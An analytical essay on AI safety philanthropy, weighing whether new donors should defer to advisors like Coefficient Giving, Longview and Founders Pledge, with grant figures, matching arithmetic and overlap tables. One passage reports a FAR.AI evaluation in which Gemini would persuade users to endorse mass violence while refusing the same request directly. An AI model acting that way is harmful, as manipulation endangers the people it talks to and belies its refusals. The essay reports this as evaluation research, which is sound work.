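Finally, Open Philanthropy thought the whole field was short of money. It estimated philanthropic spending on climate risk at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. This argument has weakened quickly. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now says that the main limit is staff time. A new donor who only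 adds money to grants the staff have already found probably helps less than she would have in 2024, and one who asks for a custom portfolio uses some of that scarce staff time.

### Two to five times as cost-effective

For these reasons, Open Philanthropy said that when outside donors asked for advice, it could typically recommend grants it believed were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the grants Good Ventures would drop first if its budget shrank a little. If that is right, a new donor's $1 million could do as much good as an extra $2 million to $5 million from Good Ventures.

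The comparison is with Good Ventures' marginal grants, the weakest it makes, so a grant could be twice as good as those and still be worse than most of what the foundation funds.

Open Philanthropy's staff also supplied both sides of the ratio, since they judged the outside grants and the marginal ones, and the ratio appeared in an appeal for donors. The October post, the relaunch essay and Berger's 2026 letter give no calculation for the range, and there may not be a formal one. In the relaunch essay, Coefficient Giving said that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of each grant is less useful when a goal is very hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of a bioterrorist catastrophe. It then relies more on qualitative comparisons and stack ranking, which orders candidates from best to worst. A ranking doesn't show how much better one grant is than another, so "two to five times" is probably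 closer to an informed guess than to a measurement.

There is some support for it from outside the organization. In 2024, Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, described what he had seen as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety but had recently stopped funding several kinds of work:

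- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- "post-alignment" causes, such as digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences) and the regulation of explosive economic growth
- the rationality community, including the forum LessWrong
- outreach to high school students

Other groups got less than they might have for practical reasons. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear to be influenced by an American organization, and Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire people to assess technical research. Todd guessed that many organizations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the grant round he had worked on.

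Todd's estimate overlaps with the lower part of Open Philanthropy's range. It is one person's judgement, and he shares much of Open Philanthropy's outlook, but he had compared applications from groups that Good Ventures wouldn't fund.

Some of the gaps he described have since narrowed. He placed most work on agent foundations (mathematical theory about how an ideal reasoner would make decisions) below Open Philanthropy's bar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grant list names Tallinn and Moskovitz as joint sources of $203,000 for a network of agent foundations researchers. Moskovitz's money got there through another fund's selection process, which is one way an existing donor can widen his giving without any new donor.

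Todd also suggested that smaller donors could act as "angel donors" alongside Open Philanthropy, finding new organizations that needed less than $250,000 and passing them on for it to scale up. Although his article was about what Open Philanthropy had missed, he told people who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to contact it, and he mentioned Longview as another source of advice.

### How much a matched dollar unlocks

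Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees wanted less than half of their money to come from any one source. Open Philanthropy said this could create an implicit match, in which each $1 from another funder lets Good Ventures give about $1 more. It had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

The size of an implicit match depends on the grantee's cap. Suppose a grantee lets one funder supply at most a share c of its budget. If other donors give X and the incumbent gives Y, then Y can be at most c(X + Y), which rearranges to:

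Y ≤ X × c / (1 − c)

Each extra outside dollar therefore lets the incumbent give up to c/(1 − c) dollars more. That is $1.00 with a 50% cap and about $0.67 with a 40% cap. Open Philanthropy didn't state a cap, but "about $1" is consistent with a cap just under 50%. A group with a 40% cap and $3 million from other donors can accept $2 million from Good Ventures. If a new donor adds $1 million, that limit rises to about $2.67 million.

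The extra room matters only if Good Ventures wants to give more and the cap prevents it. If Good Ventures gives this group $1 million, it could already double its grant without anyone's help.

Suppose Good Ventures would otherwise have spent the unlocked money on its marginal grant, where a dollar is worth 1, and a dollar given to the matched group is worth v. With a 50% cap, each outside dollar produces v and also moves one Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth v, for a total of 2v − 1. If the group is only as good as the marginal grant, the total is 1 and the match has added nothing. If it is 1.5 times as good, the total is 2, and if it is three times as good, the total is 5. A full match could therefore produce the whole range that Open Philanthropy claimed, but only at groups that are much better than its marginal grant and that it can't fund any further. Open Philanthropy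 didn't say whether it had reasoned this way.

Critics can object that incumbent funders match gifts only to groups they already approve of, so grantee overlap among matched grants is 100% by definition. A match also discourages donors from disagreeing with the incumbent. If the Anthropic engineer with $1 million can have her gift doubled at one group but not at another, and she counts the matching money at full value, she will choose the second group only if she thinks it is at least twice as good.

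Having several donors does give a grantee some independence. Todd called it "an extreme degree of centralisation" that groups often got 80% of their money from one donor. A group with several funders can survive losing one, or publish something that one of them dislikes, but only if the funders decide separately. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, an interview for the news site Semafor, Smith (2026) named Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the two likely main vehicles for the new AI fortunes. If a grantee's other donors all follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the grantee has more donors but could lose them all at once.

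### Longview's rule for filling gaps

When advising mid-sized donors, Longview Philanthropy looks for gaps that the largest donors leave or can't fill. It similarly claims that donations to fill these gaps can be "several times more valuable" than money from existing donors. Like Open Philanthropy, it gave no calculation.

A version of the rule also applies to Longview's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which made six grants in 2025 from $1.5 million given by 2,171 donors. According to Longview Philanthropy's EA Forum post *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), one test for a grant is whether the project would benefit from diverse funding, because support from many small donors can help an organization show that it is independent of major funders and industry. Grantees often but not always pass this test. They must also have a public case for their work that appeals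 to a wide range of donors, which favours groups whose work is easy to explain. Longview says its private funds can support riskier or confidential projects, so outsiders probably can't see its most unusual grants.

In the same post, Longview named three areas its AI team had supported in 2025. It called US policy advocacy underfunded and described digital sentience and hardware-enabled mechanisms as emerging fields it had helped catalyze. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into AI chips that let someone check or restrict how people use the chips.

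The evidence that Longview widened what gets funded is weakest for hardware. Open Philanthropy had already funded the Center for a New American Security and RAND to study technical approaches to AI security, including enforcement mechanisms on chips, so Longview seems to have enlarged a field that Open Philanthropy helped to start. Funding advocacy fits the argument that policy groups need varied funders, but Longview didn't name its grantees. Digital sentience is the clearest example of widening, because it was on Todd's list of things Good Ventures had stopped funding.

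Longview's growth may make the rule harder to follow. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running tally on the EA Forum, Longview gave about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $350 million in 2026. Small groups that the incumbent has overlooked may not be able to use that much money. Longview's grant records will be better evidence of whether it follows the rule than its stated intentions.

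### The dispute over the Digital Sentience Fund

Longview Philanthropy set up the Digital Sentience Consortium with two other funders, The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, to support research and applied work on digital sentience. In Longview's *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, the organizer said he had thought for years that the area was "seriously overlooked." After the first round closed, about $2.5 million of vetted projects were still unfunded, and Longview invited donors to pay for them through a new fund.

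Longview Philanthropy's Digital Sentience Fund supports fellowships and career changes, research into whether AI systems meet proposed indicators of consciousness, and legal work on how institutions might represent digital minds. It also helps outside researchers develop assessments and guidance for AI companies. Longview opened a second call for proposals in 2026.

In November 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote on the EA Forum that he endorsed Longview's Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, though he held this view weakly and hadn't looked into it much. He expected the Digital Sentience Fund to pay for miscellaneous research and unfocused recruitment. He wanted grantmakers to start from a goal, either preventing an AI takeover or making the long-term future go well if no takeover happens, and work backwards to the projects that would achieve it.

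Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, replied that the second of these was his goal, as long as the work was fairly directly related to the wellbeing of AIs. The work Stein-Perlman liked would probably be near the top of Freitas-Groff's list too. But he thought broader research and recruitment were among the best ways to get there, because the field needs engineers, lawyers and policy researchers and has few of them so far. A funder can choose which professions to recruit from and suggest topics, but can't target much more precisely than that.

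He also estimated that about 50% of the money had gone to field-building, 40% to research, a little over 10% to work with AI companies and 10% to everything else (the figures add up to more than 100%). Perhaps a tenth of the field-building and a quarter of the research concerned the role of AI minds in society, or about 15% of the total. He said he was especially keen to expand work on that subject.

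Stein-Perlman was "somewhat glad" to hear this but still thought the field-building was worth almost nothing. He expected most recruits to study whether AIs are conscious or how to improve their welfare in the short term. He cared more about which kinds of minds an advanced civilization would eventually spread through the universe, and doubted that a funder could steer people toward that question later. He conceded that he didn't know of any great grants the fund was missing. Derek Shiller, another commenter, found the distinction odd. He thought the kinds of minds people build in large numbers will depend on how society answers a political question, and that the best preparation is a community with a reputation for good research and good relationships with decision-makers.

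This case counts against the inheritance argument. Longview backed an agenda that the incumbent had reportedly dropped, and did so again the next year, even though Good Ventures' grants probably covered around half of Longview's running costs. However, Longview widened the range of topics more than the range of outlooks. Stein-Perlman and Freitas-Groff both judged the fund by its effect on the long-term future, and no one in the exchange argued that money for AI sentience should go to people whom AI is already harming.

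### Technical research before Open Philanthropy scaled up

Open Philanthropy's best-documented blind spot is technical safety research. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical projects in 2024, and that this rate of spending was "too slow." One reason was that it had trouble hiring senior staff and failed to find an outside expert to lead the work. The other was that its earlier technical grants had been disappointing, and it didn't change its view fast enough when better AI models made the research more productive. A donor who relied only on Open Philanthropy then would probably have had the same doubts about technical research.

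The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) was already making grants in the area. JueYan Zhang, who had worked at a hedge fund for a decade so he could give away his earnings, has run it since it began in September 2023. It pools money from several donors, whom an unfinished profile describes as giving between $100,000 and $10 million a year (Manifold, 2025). The fund has no application form, so Zhang approaches projects or they approach him.

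The fund can make small grants that a large funder might miss. A UK government institute that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities offered a short-term contract to a researcher at a US university, but couldn't sponsor a visa for such a brief job. Zhang heard about the problem from someone affiliated with the institute, checked two references and recommended a grant.

In its October 2025 post, Open Philanthropy said it was glad that AISTOF had done "some independent funding" of technical work before Open Philanthropy increased its own funding that year. Berger later reported that its technical grants rose from $46 million in 2024 (a slight revision of the earlier figure) to $157 million in 2025.

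AISTOF was too small to have filled the gap. According to an undated staff profile, Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, the fund had raised more than $10 million and paid out more than $7 million since it began. Those payouts cover governance as well as technical work, and they come to less than a sixth of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical research in 2024 alone, a slow year for it. The total has since passed $30 million and 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, but the fund's public descriptions don't specify how much went to technical research. Berger attributed the increase to better AI models making the research more tractable. He didn't mention AISTOF, so there is no sign that its grants influenced Open Philanthropy's decision.

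AISTOF's donors also delegated their decisions, but to someone who was willing to fund technical work earlier. He isn't a complete outsider, since his profile on Manifund, a platform for funding projects, lists him as chair of the investment committee at Founders Pledge. Open Philanthropy called AISTOF and Longview independent of itself and publicly offered to connect its own donors with their funds. A donor who accepts gets a second judgment about what to fund, but from a fund that Open Philanthropy chose.

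## The argument that new donors should rely on experienced grantmakers

Relying on an advisor can be sensible even if all of a donor's money goes to groups that Good Ventures already funds. Most people who got rich at a technology company don't know which AI safety organizations do good work, and finding out could take them years. A newcomer who judges alone may see what the specialists have missed, but she may also pay for projects they turned down for good reasons.

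Lack of time is a large part of what Kat Rosqueta called the "ignorance gap". David Callahan, founder and editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people are busy and often give little or nothing in the early years. Without an advisor, many donors may leave their money where it is.

Anna McKelvey, the donor to the lead fund, gives through collaboratives to avoid repeating other people's work. Marie Dageville told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that she also turned to collaboratives, joining every one she could, because she had no background in philanthropy when she started. She said it helped not to be the only person deciding, because she wasn't an expert. She also learned a lot that way, which suggests that relying on others can be a stage in a donor's education. Neither woman was talking about AI safety, though, where results are much harder to measure than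 in lead poisoning.

Cari Tuna is a good example of an AI safety donor who benefited from trusting specialists. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford University's philanthropy centre (Stanford PACS), she said that her heart was in global health for most of her time as a donor. She was glad that her staff worked on AI safety from 2015, but didn't fully share their sense of urgency. She came to share it by watching AI progress and trusting the colleagues closest to the subject. If she had followed her own instincts, the field might have lost its main funder while it was still little known.

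But those colleagues held an unusual view in 2015. A donor who follows Coefficient Giving today is following the largest funder in the field, not betting on particular people as Tuna did. Tuna also regrets how slowly the organization acted on lead. Staff identified it as a possible focus in 2019 but held back, partly to wait for more data.

### Poor feedback

Berger argues for advice partly because philanthropy has poor feedback loops, so a foundation can repeat a mistake for years without noticing. In 2022, Open Philanthropy tried to create some of the missing feedback with its $150 million Regranting Challenge. According to Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy gave money to the Gates Foundation and other funders with expertise it lacked, partly to test a way of moving resources to the most effective funders.

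This is a good argument for hiring someone who checks results, but a weaker one for trusting experience, because specialists learn from the same poor feedback. Someone who has made AI safety grants for ten years has rarely found out whether a grant made a catastrophe less likely. Berger has also said that in "hits-based" giving, perhaps 1% of the bets produce the value of the whole portfolio. At that rate, a grantmaker who has made 200 grants would expect about two hits, too few to separate skill from luck.

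Experience probably helps most with questions whose answers soon become clear, such as whether a team can hire, whether its budget makes sense and whether its director keeps promises. It helps less with predicting which research agenda will matter in ten years. A donor could reasonably defer to experienced grantmakers on questions about a team and still form her own view of its research agenda.

### Wenar's and Reich's doubts

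Leif Wenar, who doubts that these advisors are as well informed as they think, raised similar doubts about foreign aid long before the AI boom. In *Poverty is No Pond*, Wenar (2010) posed the Donor's Question, which a donor would need to answer before giving: how will each dollar affect the long-term wellbeing of people in other countries? Although hundreds of thousands of people work for aid agencies and thousands more study them, he found that experts rarely addressed the question and disagreed even about which methods and data to use. He attributed this mainly to the complexity of the places where the agencies work and the difficulty of collecting data there.

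Wenar concluded that donors must act without knowing that they will help, and must accept that they might do harm. He did not conclude that aid fails. AI safety grantmakers face an even harder version of the Donor's Question, because they are trying to prevent events that have never happened. If they agree with one another more than aid experts do, better data is probably not the reason. But Wenar's argument also gives a new donor reason to doubt her own judgement, except on matters she knows at first hand. That is why he would like Anthropic's staff to fund improvements to their own industry.

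Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, recommended delegating to advisors when he debated Berger on 9 July 2026, although he is a longstanding critic of big philanthropy. In the transcript, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he says that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend their fortunes while alive and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. The Gates Foundation also meant to stay lean, he said, and now employs one or two thousand people. Giving through an organization that already has the staff, such as Coefficient Giving with its 180 people, lets donors do all three.

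Reich doubts how much the staff can know. He said that effective altruism as now practised, including Coefficient Giving's approach, may in some respects have strayed too far from effectiveness, and that much of any bet on events 300 years away is guesswork. He added that philanthropists, founders and effective altruists are not known for humility about their own knowledge. Donors who are unsure what to do or whether to trust Coefficient Giving could give to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. So his argument for advisors is mostly about convenience, and a donor could accept it while doubting that the advisors have chosen the right agendas.

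He also sees large-scale philanthropy as an exercise of power that deserves public scrutiny. Berger replied that even very large gifts resemble ordinary personal giving, in which people try to realize their own vision of a good world. That defence applies better to a donor who makes her own choices than to one who leaves them to Berger's staff.

Berger expects new donors to defer to organizations like his "well under 50 percent" of the time, partly because the OpenAI Foundation, which holds about half the money, won't defer to Coefficient Giving at all. He was speaking of philanthropy in general, and donors could defer more often in AI safety, where there are fewer advisors. Berger and Reich also have a shared history, since Reich was on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, when the two organizations separated. Asterisk receives funding from Coefficient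 Giving.

### Four opinions with a shared mistake

Some simple arithmetic shows how much worse new donors' judgement could be before they would do better to defer. Suppose that k people each estimate how much good a project would do, and that the variance of each person's error (its average squared size, if errors average zero) is v. The correlation between any two people's errors is r, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The variance of the average of their estimates is the sum of k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of rv, divided by k². This simplifies to:

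v × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding people shrinks the second term but never the first, so no number of people can average away a mistake they all share.

Suppose, for illustration, that four donors use the same advisor, or advisors who think alike, and that their errors have variance v = 1 and correlation r = 0.8. The average of their judgments has an error variance of 0.85, only slightly better than one donor's. With 100 such donors it would still be 0.802. Four donors without an advisor might make less similar mistakes. If their r is 0.1, the variance of their average is 0.325 × v, which is lower than the advised group's unless their v exceeds about 2.6, meaning that their typical error is about 1.6 times as large. New donors could therefore be much worse judges individually and still do better as a group.

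This result depends on the unadvised donors differing from one another. Many of the expected donors work at the same company, and some attend the same effective altruism conferences. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 even without advice, the unadvised donors lose their advantage once v exceeds about 1.4, which means their typical error is only 17% larger than the advised donors'.

Grantmakers can agree without making correlated errors. For example, four grantmakers who reject a project because its director misled an earlier funder may all be right. High overlap among advisors' grantees could therefore mean that the advisors share good evidence or that they share a mistake, as Open Philanthropy's staff did when they were too slow to fund technical research.

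A poor judge can still improve a group's estimate if her errors are unrelated to the group's. Suppose the four advised donors consult a newcomer whose errors have a variance of 3 and are unrelated to theirs. If they give her opinion a weight of 22%, the variance of the combined estimate falls from 0.85 to about 0.66. The newcomer therefore needn't either defer entirely to the specialists or ignore them.

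### Several funders instead of one

However, each funder usually pays for the projects it likes rather than averaging its opinion with those of other funders, so a good project may need only one supporter. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four funders has a 0.3 chance of backing a good project. If they all follow the same judgement, its chance of funding is 0.3. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76.

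Jack Lewars, who runs the donor advisory Ultra Philanthropy, uses similar reasoning to argue that the new money should create more large funders. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) writes that one program officer's decision can determine whether a grantee survives, and recalls strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. He expects smart people to catch one another's mistakes better if they work in separate organizations than if they share an office.

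Lewars concedes that newer foundations will probably make worse grants at first, poach staff from existing funders and sometimes fund the same project twice by accident. They might also hire people with the same views, in which case the field would have more funders but r would stay high. He also acknowledges a conflict of interest, since his advisory and its fund could benefit from the change he recommends.

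Independent funders also give harmful projects more chances to get funded. A safety project could, for example, speed up the development of dangerous AI. If each of four independent funders has a 0.05 chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is about 0.19, nearly four times as high. In this example, if good and harmful projects are equally common, having independent funders is worthwhile as long as a harmful project's damage is less than about 3.4 times a good project's benefit. If there are nine good projects for every harmful one, the limit is about 30 times.

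### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem, which arises when any one member of a group can act alone and the result affects everyone. In the paper's model, each agent wants to act only if the action has positive value, but estimates that value with a random error. If each agent has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For an action whose true value is −1, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

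In the model, the most optimistic member of the group decides whether to act, and the larger the group, the more its highest estimate tends to exceed the truth. This happens even though nobody is selfish or biased. The reverse happens when any one person can block an action, because then the most pessimistic member decides. The AI safety field would have a similar problem if other donors took one funder's refusal as final.

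Bostrom and colleagues propose that people who could each carry out a project alone share information, defer to a group decision, or require a better case before acting. Someone who chooses the last option asks what the project would be worth if she were the person who rated it most highly. Under their assumptions, she should act only if her estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four.

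Some people in AI safety worry that new donors will be less careful than experienced grantmakers. In *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, a Facebook debate copied to the EA Forum, one commenter, playing devil's advocate, said he was particularly scared of entrepreneurs "throwing money at projects without concern for downsides". The reply was that such donors were giving anyway and would do less harm if they had better options, and that large funders also miss risks.

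Lewars thinks the curse is a good argument against hundreds of independent funders but not against a handful. He expects fewer than fifteen large ones, and says that if they compare notes they are hardly acting unilaterally. A rule that two of the four funders must agree before anyone pays shows how much this could help:

| Project, and each funder's chance of backing it | All four follow one judgement | Independent, any one can pay | Independent, two must agree |
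|---|---|---|---|
| Good project, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Harmful project, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Good but unpopular project, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Requiring two independent approvals is better than relying on one judgement for the first two projects, but worse for the third, which might be a research agenda that only a few people understand. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, often brought about what people now regard as progress. But they suggest that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, treats the concession as a much more serious problem for their principle than they do.

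A donor can protect herself from the curse without handing over the decision. She can ask Coefficient Giving and Longview whether they have seen a project and, if they declined it, why, and then judge their reasons for herself.

### What grantmakers have measured

Whether new donors should rely on experienced grantmakers depends mostly on how much more accurate the grantmakers are, and on how much people within each group tend to make the same mistakes. It also depends on how often funders back harmful projects and how much damage those projects do. There is some public evidence on grantmakers' accuracy, but almost none on the other factors.

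Open Philanthropy's staff often make numerical forecasts about their grants, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) analysed these forecasts in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, but warned that the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and that the scored forecasts were not a random sample. GiveWell also checked forecasts about its own grants and found them slightly too optimistic. Such checks are unusual in philanthropy, and both organizations deserve credit for them. But a grantee can reach every milestone and still be pursuing a useless agenda, and neither exercise shows whether a new donor would have predicted any worse.

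Outsiders have occasionally reviewed an advisor's work. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) examined private materials on behalf of Giving What We Can, including the reasoning behind some of the fund's grants. He explained why Giving What We Can was recommending the fund and planned to give it half the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund. Giving What We Can had helped Longview create the fund, so the review was not fully independent. The review also concerned the quality of one fund, not how its managers compare with donors choosing for themselves.

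Harm is harder to measure because a funder may never learn that a project made things worse, and nobody sees the damage a rejected project would have done.

Accuracy and shared error would be easier to test. An advisor could have its own staff, another advisor's staff and several new donors separately score the same applications. The scores would immediately show how much the groups agreed. If the advisor funded some projects its own staff had ranked low, the results a few years later would begin to show whose errors were larger and which errors the groups shared. No AI safety funder appears to have published such a test.

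## Whether advised money goes to the organizations incumbents already fund

Grant records can partly test the dispute between critics and advisors. If advisors pass on incumbent priorities, most of their recommendations should go to organizations that Coefficient Giving or another established funder already supports. If they fill gaps, a good share should go elsewhere. Grantee overlap can be measured by number of grants or by dollars. A third measure, the first-funder share, is the share of grants in which the advisor was the first institution to support the grantee, not counting individual donors.

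The two overlap figures can differ a lot. An advisor who gives $1 million to one of the incumbent's grantees and $100,000 each to three other groups has an overlap of 25% by number and 77% by dollars. The dollar figure better measures where the money goes, while the count is more informative about how widely the advisor looks. Both figures count an organization as overlap even if the advisor found it and the incumbent adopted it two years later. The first-funder share captures these cases.

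### New work at a shared grantee

An organization that an incumbent already funds may spend new money on work the incumbent never paid for. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) describes a $250,000 grant to the Center for a New American Security for unofficial talks on AI governance in Northeast Asia, where Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control much of the manufacturing behind advanced chips. Open Philanthropy had already funded the same think tank to study technical ways of making AI secure. Both overlap measures would count the grant as shared, although the two funders paid for different work.

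Whether the new money produces new work depends on what the grantee would have done without it. Suppose a research group would have spent $300,000 of its general funds on a project anyway. A $500,000 grant restricted to that project adds only $200,000 to it and frees $300,000 for other uses. The group's leaders, and perhaps the large funder they have to satisfy, then effectively decide how more than half of the donor's money is spent, even though she chose the project.

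Incumbents may also adjust their own giving. Giving What We Can tells donors that, in many cases, major funders will respond to a grant from Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund by giving less to the same organization and spending the difference on other long-term projects. It thinks this is good, but warns that donors whose values differ from those funders' may disagree. A donor who gives to a shared grantee can therefore end up funding another project of the incumbent's choosing. The overlap matters to her only if the incumbent would have covered the same costs.

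### The five Founders Pledge grants of early 2026

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) is the clearest recent account of an advisor's AI grants. It describes five grants totaling $1,164,600. Founders Pledge members gave $200,000 of this, and the rest came from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund.

Three of the grants concern tests of AI models. The EU AI Office was due to gain binding powers over the developers of the most capable models on 2 August 2026, and Founders Pledge thought it lacked the means to use them. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got $500,000 to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, for a consortium working with the Office. Apart Research, which usually runs weekend hackathons and fellowships to find new safety researchers, got $200,000 for a six-month task force on the same subject. The EvalEval Coalition, a 400-member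 group that has built a common format for reporting test results, got $63,000 for a public dashboard where policymakers can compare those results.

The other two grants are meant to protect and coordinate institutions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, got $100,000 for polling and press work to defend the UK's AI safety infrastructure, which Founders Pledge thinks a less supportive government could dismantle. Future Matters, a nonprofit in Berlin, got $301,600 to run coordination groups for about 130 organizations that work on AI policy and biosecurity. Founders Pledge wrote that when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, dozens of these organizations each worked out a response alone, duplicating work and contradicting each other in public.

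The table compares the five with Coefficient Giving's records and the 2025 list of Jaan Tallinn's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Grantee | Founders Pledge, 2026 | Coefficient Giving's earlier grants | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | At least $39.2 million since December 2022 | $919,000 |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | None apparent | Not listed |
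| Apart Research | $200,000 | $130,050 in December 2022 | Not listed |
| CLTR | $100,000 | Unconfirmed | $565,000 |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | Unconfirmed | Not listed |

FAR.AI is the most heavily shared of the five. The earliest dated grant, for $625,000, is in Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*. Three more, totaling $3.2 million, paid for alignment research projects and a workshop. Two much larger grants followed in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*, a third-party copy of the funder's records, lists an April grant of $6.65 million over two years for events and outreach. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years from September for a larger technical team, fellowships and a governance team.

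In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI thanks "a diverse group of leading organizations" for the year's commitments and presents the mix of funders as a source of independence. Open Philanthropy probably supplied most of the total, since its two grants come to $35.3 million. Spread over their terms, those grants pay FAR.AI about $12.9 million a year. The $500,000 from Founders Pledge is about 4% of that, too little to change whom FAR.AI depends on.

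Apart Research is a much weaker case of overlap. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2022)* records two grants for four hackathons, and Founders Pledge has now given Apart more than that in a single grant. In 2026, one could reasonably say that the incumbent does not "already fund" Apart.

CLTR's entry comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, which lists Founders Pledge's US charity as the recipient of the $565,000 on CLTR's behalf. American funders often route gifts to foreign groups through a US charity, so this is not evidence that one funder advised the other. But Founders Pledge presumably knew, when it chose CLTR, that an established funder had chosen it too. Longview's public fund also gave CLTR $150,000 in 2024.

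Both overlap measures depend heavily on which funders count as incumbents and how far back the count goes. In the next table, the lower figure in each range counts only confirmed grants. The higher figure assumes that Coefficient Giving has also funded CLTR and the EvalEval Coalition recently enough to count under each rule.

| Rule for counting a grantee as shared | Overlap by number | Overlap by dollars |
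|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving has funded it at any time | 2 to 4 of 5 | 60% to 74% |
| Coefficient Giving has funded it since the start of 2024 | 1 to 3 of 5 | 43% to 57% |
| Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund has funded it | 3 to 4 of 5 | 69% to 74% |

The first-funder share is low under any rule. FAR.AI, Apart and CLTR already had institutional money. Future Matters had at least the prospect of some, because Giving Green's *Future Matters* (2025) announced a planned grant for the nonprofit's climate program. Founders Pledge might have been the first funder of only the EvalEval Coalition, which accounts for 5% of the dollars. If a first grant for AI work counts, Future Matters could qualify too, raising the maximum to two in five grants and 31% of the dollars. Even that maximum is generous, since other organizations had started two of the coordination groups and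 handed them over when they couldn't sustain them.

Founders Pledge gave most of its money to organizations that incumbents had already backed, and it rarely if ever discovered a new one. But the 60% of dollars that counted as shared might all be new if judged by project instead of by organization. The two grantees with confirmed money from Coefficient Giving, FAR.AI and Apart, both got their Founders Pledge grants to fund tests of manipulation for a European regulator, and none of the recorded descriptions of Coefficient Giving's grants to them mentions that subject. Founders Pledge says it chose the subject partly because Google is the only major AI company whose published safety framework treats manipulation as a capability to track.

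There are two reasons for doubt. First, general support can pay for anything, and FAR.AI's new governance team, which Coefficient Giving is funding, is supposed to work with EU policymakers on standards and ways to verify companies' safety claims, which is close to what Founders Pledge paid for. Second, it is unclear whether FAR.AI, with $28.7 million of new money, needed another $500,000 to meet an August deadline, though most of the earlier grant may be committed to other staff.

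The other reason concerns how Founders Pledge chose FAR.AI. Founders Pledge cited an earlier FAR.AI test showing that Google's Gemini model would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence while refusing to help with the same request made directly. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. That is a good reason to fund the team, and an independent donor could have given it too. But FAR.AI was able to build this record partly because Open Philanthropy had supported it since 2022. Organizations that Open Philanthropy turned down have had fewer chances to produce results that would impress other donors.

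Tallinn's matching pledges may have given Founders Pledge another reason to fund organizations he already supports. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised FAR.AI 25 cents for each outside dollar raised by 30 September 2026, up to $719,000, and promised to match gifts to CLTR one for one, up to $38,000. If earlier gifts hadn't used up these pledges, the grants from Founders Pledge would have brought in another $125,000 for FAR.AI and $38,000 for CLTR. The three grantees missing from Tallinn's 2025 list had no such match.

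### What Longview has published

Longview is a larger AI safety advisor than Founders Pledge but has published less. In an EA Forum post of 19 November 2025, it said it had directed over $50 million to more than 50 projects that year. Its public Emerging Challenges Fund took in $1.5 million, so at most about 3% of the money went through the one Longview fund that reports to the public.

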